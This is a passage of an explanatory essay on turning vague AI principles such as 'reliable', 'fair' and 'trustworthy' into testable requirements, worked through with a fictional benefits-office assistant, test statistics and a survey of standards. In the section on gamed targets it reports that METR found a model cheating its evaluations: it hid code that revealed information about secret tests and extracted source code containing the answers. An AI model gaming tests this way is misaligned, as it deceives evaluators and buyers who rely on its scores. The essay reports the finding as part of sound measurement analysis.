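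Drafters who are uncomfortable setting a number often write "acceptable" or "appropriate" instead, which can make the definition circular again. A supplier asked what error rate is acceptable may answer that it is one at which people can rely on the assistant. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". It partly avoids the circularity by requiring providers to declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use, but the provider still makes the initial choice.

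European technical standards are supposed to help here, because a system that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and that the others were still in development. For now, an office that wants a threshold has to set one itself. It should record who chose the number and what they thought the consequences of a failure would be, so that others can later challenge their reasoning.

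### How many tests are enough

A threshold is only useful if someone can show that a system meets it. Suppose the office wants evidence that the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of claims, and it plans to run *n* test claims and accept the assistant only if all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a single test succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office wants an assistant right at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of getting through:

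(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is 298.07, so the office needs 299 tests. A useful approximation is 3/*p*. The last column below assumes that a caseworker takes 20 minutes to establish the right answer to each claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Caseworker's time |
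|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 hours |

Making the threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. The strictest limit suggested earlier for the assistant, one grave violation in 10,000 claims, is in the last row, and a single caseworker would need about six years to check it. Testing alone can't show that the most demanding systems are reliable enough. Checking aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single test system. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why such claims also need other evidence, and why that evidence is limited too. For the benefits office, it makes more sense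 to prevent the gravest violations with a technical control, such as a block on filings that end a payment, than to measure how rare they are.

The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in twenty, not that the assistant is 95% certain to be good enough. If the supplier can try again with fresh claims after each failure, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The contract should therefore fix the number of attempts.

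The rule also makes it hard for good products to pass. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of claims, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure, and one that fails on 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the office allows one failure, it needs 473 tests for the same confidence, but a good assistant is then more likely to pass.

The same reasoning applies to the requirement from the beginning of the example, that the assistant agree with the rules on at least 97 of every 100 claims. If the office applies that figure to a sample of 500 claims, it will accept up to 15 errors. An assistant that is wrong on 3.5% of all claims breaks the requirement, but it would make 15 or fewer errors in nearly a third of such samples. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%, the office could accept at most 8 errors. A requirement should therefore state whether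 its figure refers to the sample or to all claims.

All these numbers depend on the assumptions that the tests are independent, the test claims are representative, and the system stays the same, each of which fails easily.

Three hundred tests are not independent if the office makes them by rewording each of 30 claims in ten ways. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the office effectively has 30 tests, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Running one claim 300 times would measure only the assistant's consistency on that claim. Dependence can also make calculations about safeguards wrong. If the assistant fails on 1% of claims and a second AI system misses 1% of errors, multiplying those rates to get one uncaught failure in 10,000 is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model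 often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates gave a false result.

A random sample reflects the ordinary mix of claims but includes few from small groups. Among 299 claims, about 30 will come from people with irregular earnings, and finding no failures in those 30 rules out only failure rates above about 9.5% for that group. The office would need to test 299 of their claims to make them the same promise as everyone else. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests where failures are most likely or most severe, because random tests may hardly ever reach those cases. To get the overall failure rate from such tests, the office has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of the operational profile.

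The system may change the next morning, and results for the old version may then no longer hold. Pan and colleagues propose a written "reliability case" that lists the changes after which the evidence is no longer valid. The AI Act similarly defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. That definition is too loose for the office, since a new model could double the error rate on some claims without clearly meeting it. The office could instead list the changes after which the supplier must repeat the tests, starting with any change of model.

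Once the assistant is in use, its records are also evidence, provided the office counts the claims handled. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports don't give a rate without a measure of exposure. Twelve wrong refusals in a month would be a good result if the assistant had handled 20,000 claims, but a terrible one if it had handled 50.

### From the concept to the measure

A test can satisfy every statistical assumption and still measure the wrong thing. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues offer a way to examine this, using four levels borrowed from political science. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematised concept is the specific definition someone adopts. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as a set of questions with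 scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

They complain that people who evaluate AI tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. For the benefits office, that would mean going from "reliable" to a monthly accuracy score without writing down that "reliable" means correct decisions as a share of all claims started. The missing definition matters when people disagree. A caseworker who objects that the score leaves out lost forms is disputing the definition, while one who objects that the test claims are too easy accepts the definition and disputes the instrument. Without a written definition, the two complaints sound alike, and nobody knows which one to answer by collecting more data.

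Wallach and colleagues then ask whether the measurements are valid in several senses, some of which are easy to check for the assistant. The test claims should cover everything in the definition, including claims from people who move house partway through. The score should agree with other signs of the same thing, so if accuracy and successful appeals both rise, something is wrong with one of those measures. The score also should not change with things it isn't supposed to measure. If it improves when the assistant only becomes more polite, politeness is influencing the scorer.

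Published tests often fall short of this. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Roughly four in five defined what they set out to measure, which is more than the Rome Call does for reliability, but about half of those definitions were contested. Only about one in six benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Bean and colleagues also warn against accidentally measuring extra skills, as when a reasoning test marks a right answer wrong because of its format. Their review did not cover the tests that public bodies use when buying software, which may be better or worse.

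Convenience can also distort the choice of tasks. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that evaluators prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out much of the mess of real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overstate what the systems can do there. He is arguing a case, and OpenAI's figures are affected by a changing mix of tasks. But the bias he describes is plausible, and the office could introduce it without noticing. Its 500 past claims are tidy records because a caseworker has already turned each claimant's story into dates and amounts. Testing an assistant on those records would not show whether it can work out what a claimant means by "a few shifts".

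### Unchecked judges and gamed targets

Since caseworkers' time is expensive, the office may want a second AI system to mark the assistant's answers. A correct answer then means whatever the second system accepts, so the office has to ask whether that system is reliable. If a third system checks the second, the same question arises about the third. Rabanser and colleagues warn of the same "potential regress" when agents monitor agents, because the monitors inherit the weaknesses of the agents they supervise.

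A judge that runs on the same model as the assistant can substantially understate the assistant's error rate. Suppose both misread irregular earnings in the same way. The assistant gets 8% of claims wrong, and the judge misses 60% of those errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct answers. The judge then reports an error rate of 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 4.1%, and the assistant passes a limit of 5%.

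People can end the regress at the first step by checking the judge against something that doesn't depend on it. If two caseworkers decide a sample of claims by hand, the office can estimate the share of errors that the judge misses, *m*, and the share of correct answers that it rejects, *f*. It can then correct the reported rate *q*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

With the figures above, this recovers the true 8%. The sample has to include many answers that the judge accepted, because the errors it missed are among them. Caseworkers also make mistakes, but their decisions can serve as a base case because they can reach them without the assistant or the judge.

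A judge that works well in a trial may do worse once money depends on its verdicts. The supplier will study what the judge rewards, and the system may find ways to score well without doing the task. METR encountered the second problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) reported that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. They defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, and they detected more of it than in any other public model they had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

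OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though the findings are unfavorable to the company. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model. The result is still awkward for anyone who defines reliability by a score, because the same runs produce different scores depending on whether a successful cheat counts as a success, a failure or a test to leave out.

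The office would have to decide this in advance. It could keep its test claims secret, draw new ones for each round, and count any use of the answer key as a failed claim. Someone would also have to read a sample of the assistant's logs, because a decision copied from the key looks the same as one reached correctly.

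## Rewriting the principle, for reliability and for similar terms

The benefits office has to record its decisions about functions, test claims and copied answer keys somewhere, and the Rome Call's single sentence is too short to include them. Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before anyone builds or buys it, treat "the system shall be reliable" as a standard example of a bad requirement. The engineering standard IEEE 830 (1998) lists "works well" as unverifiable because nobody can define "well". Its successor, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018), calls for every requirement to be verifiable, meaning that someone can prove to the customer's satisfaction that the system meets it.

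### From a quality to a requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 suggests building a requirement from a condition, a subject, an action, an object and a constraint. A requirement for the fictional assistant might read, "When a claimant confirms the form, the assistant files it within five minutes." The standard also warns against superlatives, subjective words such as "user-friendly", and loopholes such as "if possible" and "as appropriate". A drafter can search a text for such wording in a few minutes.

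The same standard advises against negative statements. This advice is harder to follow because, as Leveson pointed out, most safety limits are negative. The office can often solve the problem by giving the duty to a different part of the system. No test can cover every occasion on which "the assistant must not end a payment without confirmation" applies. But if the filing system must reject any filing that would end a payment without a caseworker's confirmation, a tester can submit an unconfirmed filing and check that the system rejects it.

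Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman start from particular situations in their textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*. They observe that the names of qualities are of little use by themselves, and that people waste time arguing over which quality a problem belongs to. If a flood of malicious requests brings a service down, specialists in security, availability, performance and usability could all claim the failure as theirs. The textbook avoids this argument with "quality attribute scenarios", which have six parts. One for the benefits assistant could be:

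- Source: a claimant with two employers
- Stimulus: she submits her form while the earnings database isn't responding
- Artefact: the assistant's income calculation
- Environment: the last day before her deadline
- Response: the assistant files the claim, marks the earnings as unconfirmed and alerts a caseworker
- Response measure: within five minutes, in at least 99 of every 100 such cases

The office can test this scenario without deciding whether it concerns reliability, robustness or safety. But each scenario covers only one situation, so the office would need dozens and would still miss situations nobody thought of.

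Tom Gilb's notation in *Competitive Engineering* (2005) works better for quantities. It separates the scale, which is the unit for expressing a quality, from the meter, which is the procedure for finding where a system stands on that scale. It also separates the level at which a system fails from the level that its makers hope to reach:

- Scale: failed claims per 100 claims started
- Meter: two caseworkers decide a sample of claims without seeing the assistant's answers
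- Past: 4, by caseworkers last year
- Fail: more than 3
- Goal: 1, by the end of the second year

If the office set only one number, it would have to choose between a modest figure that the supplier has no reason to beat and an ambitious one that the office won't enforce. Gilb also puts angle brackets around any word that still lacks a definition, so that nobody mistakes a phrase like "an acceptable number of errors" for finished text.

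### A procedure and a clause template

A drafter can combine these methods in six steps:

1. Collect five to ten incidents that would make people call the system unreliable, from complaints, appeals or similar systems, and write each one as a scenario.
2. Sort the incidents by the meaning of "reliable" that they violate. Keep the meanings whose violations do the most damage, and give each its own clause.
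3. Fill in the nine lines of the template below for each clause.
4. Remove loopholes and undefined adjectives, then run the circularity tests on the clause and its glossary together.
5. Describe a system that meets the clause but that nobody would want. If this is easy, add a limit.
6. Show the clause and the incidents to a caseworker, a claimant and the supplier, and ask each of them which incidents break it. Rewrite the clause where they disagree.

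| Line | What to write | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named meaning | One meaning, under its own name | Each reader chooses a different meaning |
| Function | What the system does and for whom, in terms that a checker can look for | The supplier says that the failed task was never part of the purpose |
| Conditions | The users, inputs, load and connected systems that the clause covers | Every failure becomes an exception |
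| Measure | What someone counts, and out of what total | Crashed sessions disappear from the total |
| Threshold | A number, or a plain yes or no | Someone decides what is "acceptable" after seeing the results |
| Evidence | Who tests, on which cases, how many times, and when they test again | The supplier marks its own work |
| Person responsible | A post whose holder can stop the system | Several people report the problem and nobody acts |
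| Consequence of a breach | What happens to the system, and what the people harmed receive | The clause is only advice |
| Date of review | A date, and the events that bring it forward | The limits stay in force after the system has changed |

The threshold can be a pass-or-fail test instead of a percentage. In the reliability principle for AI financial services from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, one clause requires that users keep access to all core account functions when the AI fails, through a channel that doesn't depend on AI and that they can reach without using the failed system. An inspector can check this by switching the AI off. Another clause uses the word "reliable" itself, requiring outputs to be "factually correct, current, and reliable". But the principle's footnotes are a good model for a drafter with several principles. They put accuracy under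 reliability, and treat whether a product keeps to an accurate answer when a user pressures it as a matter of honesty.

The lines for conditions and review depend on each other. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a short European guideline, recommends documenting the assumptions and conditions under which a system was meant to work, because the system may slowly drift from its designers' intentions. At each review, reviewers can compare that record with how people now use the system.

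### The reliability principle in three layers

For the benefits office, the rewritten text has a principle that should last for years, a definition that should rarely change, and a schedule of requirements that the office can revise as it learns. The principle replaces "AI systems must be able to work reliably":

> Reliability: the assistant must decide claims as the benefit rules require, and must not stop anyone's payments on its own.

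The definition determines what the office will count:

> "Reliable" means that, when residents of the region claim rent support, the assistant stays within every limit in the schedule for:
>
> (a) failed claims, which end without a result, or with a decision, amount or rule that differs from the one two caseworkers reach from the same facts;
>
> (b) handovers, which are claims it passes to a caseworker without deciding them; and
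>
> (c) unconfirmed stops, which are filings that end or reduce an existing payment before a caseworker has confirmed them.

The schedule follows the template. The "listed groups" are claimants who have irregular earnings, work for two employers, or write in a second language.

| Line | Failed claims | Handovers | Unconfirmed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named meaning | Correct performance, with crashes counted as failures | Completion | Absence of unintended harm |
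| Function | Tell the claimant whether she qualifies, the monthly amount and the rule, and file the form once she confirms it | The same | File forms |
| Conditions | Up to 400 sessions at once, with the earnings database working | The same | All conditions, including faults |
| Measure | Failed claims per 100 started | Handovers per 100 started | Unconfirmed stops that the filing system accepts |
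| Threshold | At most 3, and at most 5 in each listed group | At most 15, and at most 30 in each listed group | None |
| Evidence | Two caseworkers with three years' experience decide 500 random claims, and 200 from each listed group, in the claimants' own words; a third settles disagreements. The assistant passes with at most 8 failures in the 500 and 4 in each 200. One attempt per version | The log of all claims, every month | 100 attempted stops before each release, and the filing log every month |
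| Person responsible | Head of claims | Head of claims | Head of IT |
| Consequence of a breach | The assistant only drafts decisions until a new version passes; the office reopens the affected claims and pays what it owes | The supplier pays for the extra caseworkers' hours | The assistant stops filing that day; the office restores the payment within two working days |
| Date of review | 1 November each year, or after any change of model, tools or benefit rules | The same | The same |

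The limit of 3 failures in 100 is stricter than the caseworkers' rate of 4 in 100, because one fault in the assistant can affect every claimant in the same position. The pass marks give 95% confidence that the true rates are below the limits. An assistant that fails on 2 claims in 100 would pass the main test only about a third of the time, so the supplier should aim for about 1 failure in 100.

The weaker limit for the listed groups is a compromise to save testing time. Testing 1,100 claims already takes the two caseworkers about 730 hours, and matching the main limit would take 500 claims from each group. People with irregular earnings get a weaker promise than everyone else, even though they were the ones the assistant used to fail. The schedule shows this, so they can at least object.

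The rewritten principle has no separate clause on consistency, because rent support has written rules and any wrong decision already counts as a failed claim.

If claimants' own AI agents start sending the assistant partial questions, the office can add such questions to the conditions and the test claims without changing the principle. This keeps some of the flexibility that defenders of open wording want, but someone could make the principle meaningless by raising the limits in the schedule. To reduce that risk, the office could let the head of claims tighten a limit alone but require a governing board vote and published reasons to loosen one.

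### Catching a bad draft

Suppose the office's first definition was "The assistant is reliable if it makes sound decisions under normal operating conditions." The glossary defined a sound decision as "one on which the claimant and the office can rely", and normal operating conditions as "those in which the assistant performs dependably".

This draft passes the substitution test, but its glossary definitions are circular in two places. "Sound" is defined in terms of relying on the assistant. The circularity in "normal operating conditions" is worse, because it means no evidence can count against the assistant. If the assistant miscounts irregular earnings, it isn't performing dependably, so the conditions weren't normal and the mistake doesn't count. The draft also fails the last test, because nobody could describe an assistant that breaks this definition.

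The final version replaces "sound" with a comparison to the caseworkers' decisions, and it lists the conditions before anyone has seen how the assistant performs. The term doesn't reappear after substitution, and the other words in its definition refer to the published benefit rules and to things that someone can count. The check for deferred content found that "two caseworkers" could mean two people in their first week, so the schedule requires three years' experience. An assistant that wrongly refuses 6 claimants in every 100 clearly fails to meet the definition.

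The fifth step of the procedure revealed a different fault in an earlier schedule, which limited handovers to 15 in 100 overall but had no limit for the listed groups. Only 10 claims in 100 involve irregular earnings, so an assistant could have passed all of them to caseworkers, recorded no failures in that group and met every limit. Claimants with irregular earnings would then have waited for a caseworker while everyone else got an answer at once. The limit of 30 handovers in 100 for each group prevents this.

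### Safe, robust, secure and transparent

The same method works for other terms common in AI principles. The clauses below give only the function, measure and threshold, and the office would add the other lines of the template.

| Term | Wording to replace | Clause for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "The assistant operates safely." | When a claimant writes that she is about to lose her home, the assistant connects her to a caseworker within one working hour, in at least 99 of 100 trial messages. |
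| Robust | "The assistant is robust in real-world conditions." | When claimants make typing errors, or when one in ten requests to the earnings database fails, failed claims stay at or below 4 in 100. |
| Secure | "The assistant works securely." | Each year an outside team has ten working days and an ordinary claimant's account, and does not manage to read or change another claimant's file. |
| Transparent | "The assistant is transparent and understandable to all." | Every refusal names the rule and the earnings figure behind it, and at least 45 of 50 claimants who read a sample refusal can explain the reason and how to appeal. |
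| Fair | "The assistant treats everyone fairly." | Among claimants who qualify, the shares wrongly refused in any two listed groups differ by at most 2 percentage points, in a yearly check of 1,000 such claims from each group. |
| Trustworthy | "The assistant is trustworthy." | The assistant meets the clauses on reliability, safety, robustness, security, transparency and fairness. |

Each clause covers less than the word it replaces. The safety clause protects a claimant who is about to be evicted but not one whose letter goes to a former partner, so the office would need several safety clauses. If the office has a separate safety principle, it should move the limit on unconfirmed stops there and refer to it from the reliability definition, as Consumer Reports does with its footnotes.

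The robustness clause is specific mainly because it names the conditions. *Measuring Robustness*, a British defence training card, adds that a system should have a prepared response to unexpected inputs, such as switching to a predefined safe mode or passing the matter to a person, and that its adaptations should stay within acceptable bounds. The office can turn this advice into another clause by specifying the safe mode. For example, if the database fails for more than two minutes, the assistant could save the form and give the claimant a telephone number.

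### Fair and trustworthy

The fairness clause looks as definite as the others, but it depends on a choice that no measurement can justify. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 10% of the claimants who qualify and rightly refuses 90% of those who don't, whether or not they have children. More of the claimants with children qualify:

| Out of 1,000 claimants | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
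| Qualify | 800 | 500 |
| Qualify but are refused | 80 | 50 |
| Don't qualify and are refused | 180 | 450 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 80 / 260 ≈ 31% | 50 / 500 = 10% |

Claimants who qualify face the same risk of refusal in both groups, so the assistant satisfies the clause. But a refusal is about three times as likely to be wrong if the claimant has children, and a parent holding a refusal letter could reasonably call that unfair. If *p* is the share of a group that qualifies, *w* the share of these who are wrongly refused, and *r* the share of the others who are rightly refused, then

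share of refusals that are wrong = *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If *w* and *r* are above zero and the same in both groups, the result must differ whenever *p* does. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, 2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, 2017) proved related results for systems that score people's risk. More testing would show the office more precisely how unequal each figure is, but not which figures should be equal.

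An assistant that never wrongly refused anyone would avoid the conflict, because both figures would be zero. Reducing errors makes the choice of definition matter less, but it doesn't make the benefit rules fair. A rule that treats carers badly would still satisfy any clause that uses the benefit rules as its standard. The office can still follow the UAE guidelines and record which definition it chose and why. Another UAE Government guideline is to check whether people "in the same circumstances" receive equal treatment, but somebody still has to choose which circumstances count.

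"Trustworthy" is difficult for another reason, because in the table it is only a name for meeting six other clauses. Official documents use the word in a similar way. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for American organisations, lists seven groups of characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats being "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. If a drafter uses that list and then defines "reliable" as "worthy of trust", the definitions become circular. ISO/IEC vocabularies instead define trustworthiness as, roughly, the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This avoids the circularity but leaves open whose expectations count.

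Bundling several requirements into "trustworthy" also obscures conflicts between them. Fully explaining a refusal might mean revealing what a former partner told the office, which would improve transparency but harm privacy. "The assistant must be trustworthy" doesn't help a caseworker choose between the two, but separate clauses can be ranked by priority. Drafters should leave out "trustworthy" if they can, or use it only as a title.

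### How other bodies filled in their terms

NIST's framework uses the classical engineering definition of reliability, performing "as required", from the vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723. Borrowing the definition saves work and gives different organisations a common language, but each still has to write its own requirements.

In a 2022 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco proposed that the US Defense Department adopt most of NIST's terms. The department's five principles were that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its entry for "reliable" required that each system have well-defined uses and be tested for "safety, security, and effectiveness" within them. Probasco objects that engineers must verify these three qualities separately and by different means, and that the combination leaves out consistent performance over time. She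 would replace "reliable" with NIST's "reliability", make safety and security separate terms, and add others such as accuracy and robustness. Only "responsible" and "traceable" would keep their military definitions, because they concern the duties of commanders and staff.

Probasco is right that the combined term is hard to test. But she explains NIST's definition as a matter of consistency, with the example of an algorithm that must recognise missile carriers 99.99% of the time and may not slip to 98%. She supplied the 99.99% figure herself, and under the same definition an algorithm that slipped to 98% would still be reliable if the department required only 95%. The department's wording also included a commitment to test systems throughout their life, which NIST's definition lacks. Anyone who replaces a loose principle with a precise definition should check that no duty is lost. CSET worked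 from NIST's August 2022 draft, but the final framework kept the definition of reliability.

The UK Ministry of Defence kept its loose principle and put the details in a separate directive, JSP 936. The directive's first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), acknowledges that the principle uses "reliability" in its broadest sense. It narrows "reliable" to correct operation, meaning that behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable criteria. It also adds resilience and maintainability, which the principle didn't mention.

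JSP 936 still defers the definitions of "intended" and "acceptable", but it requires people to supply them. Project teams must define the operating context and communicate it to the risk owners. They must also set performance targets for that context and demonstrate that these are met, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry must review the directive at least every two years. Of the documents compared here, JSP 936 comes closest to filling all nine lines of the template.

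The directive has weaknesses that a drafter can learn from. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones. Teams must define performance targets, but the chapter on requirements says only that they "should" state performance requirements clearly and explain how they will show they have met them, so a team could treat the most useful part of the paperwork as optional. Where AI replaces an existing method, teams may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". A benefits assistant could meet that standard while doing much worse than caseworkers on cases involving irregular earnings. The cover note also describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet.

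Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (version 2, 2022) turns each of the company's principles into goals and each goal into requirements for product teams. The goals for reliability and safety include working out the operating conditions and ranges in which a system should perform "reliably and safely", repairing predictable failures quickly, and monitoring the system in use. The wording of the first goal is still circular, but, as in Britain, a team has to produce a document that specifies what it means for a particular product.

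VDE SPEC 90012 (2022), a specification from a German association of electrical engineers, breaks a value such as reliability into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables that an assessor can grade. The result resembles an energy label, with a rating for each value. Buyers can compare two products without agreeing on one pass mark, but they have to look up what the assessor observed to know what a C for reliability means. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* has a simpler format, with a reference, a definition and metrics for each property. One entry calls for testers to measure delays, errors and deviations, introduce errors and simulate attacks, but it does not specify what result is good enough.

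Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not use the word "reliable". It requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This distinguishes meanings that the Rome Call does not. The article also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

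The documents differ most in who chooses the figure and what happens when a system misses it:

| Document | Who sets the figure | What follows if a system misses it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | The organisation that uses it | Nothing, unless a contract or another law refers to it |
| JSP 936 | The project team, taking existing targets into account | If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry takes it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it |
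| Microsoft's standard | The product team | The company handles it internally |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | The buyer or regulator who asks for a rating | The product gets a lower rating |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The provider, until harmonised standards say more | The provider must correct or withdraw the system, and authorities can impose fines |

None of the five documents gives a general error rate, which is sensible because they cover so many kinds of system. The risk is that the supplier alone chooses the figure. JSP 936 reduces this risk by making teams consider the performance of whatever the AI replaces, which gives an outsider something to compare the target with.

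### Leaving the details to a standard

The EU's approach goes furthest in separating a lasting principle from technical detail. The Act states the requirement, and standards bodies write the detail at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Such a standard can describe test methods at greater length than a legislature would accept, and standards bodies can revise it without amending the Act.

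So far, the system has produced little that helps define reliability. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and the missing standards are one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, reports that the responsible committee has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more, but publishing a standard doesn't by itself create the presumption of conformity. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had published the reference to the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026.

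That standard covers quality management under Article 17. Meeting it can show that a supplier has procedures for controlling its work, but creates no presumption about accuracy or robustness. Those belong to a separate "AI trustworthiness framework", which will also cover logging, transparency and human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft, prEN 18229-2, with an issue date of January 2027. Even when finished, a standard written for every sector is unlikely to specify how many rent claims an assistant may get wrong.

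Defining a term by reference to a standard can also make the definition harder to access. Readers have to order the DIN draft from its publisher, while anyone can read the Rome Call for free. If the benefits office defined "reliable" by reference to a standard that people have to buy, claimants would have to pay to find out what the office had promised them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. An organisation that writes the details itself may not make them public either. The training cards on British defence AI refer readers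 to the second part of JSP 936, but according to the site's entry on *JSP 936*, that part isn't currently available to the general public.

The most serious objection is about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It asked for the affiliations of the experts involved. The European Commission had told the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them, so outsiders can't confirm or refute the complaint.

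The European Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that transparency is part of the standards bodies' code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry describes stronger safeguards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers, the standards bodies must report every six months on how they have included small companies and civil society, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before publishing its reference. Parliament and member states can also object afterwards. ETUC's trade union newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), explains that anyone from a member country with a stake in a draft can comment during its public enquiry without belonging to a standards organisation.

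These safeguards work best for mistakes that a lawyer can recognise, such as a standard that ignores part of the Act. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. But an error limit, or a choice between two measures of fairness, can look like technical content even though it determines who bears the losses. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that Anjinho had asked the Commission to make this work more transparent.

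A drafter can get the precision of a standard while avoiding much of the risk by delegating only some lines of the template to it. Methods of sampling, logging and security testing suit a standard, because experts know more about them than a benefits office does and most people affected have no reason to prefer one method to another. The office itself should choose the named meaning, the threshold and the consequence of a breach, since claimants can hold it to account for those choices. It should also cite the standard's year of publication, because a new edition could otherwise change what "reliable" means in the contract without the office's agreement.
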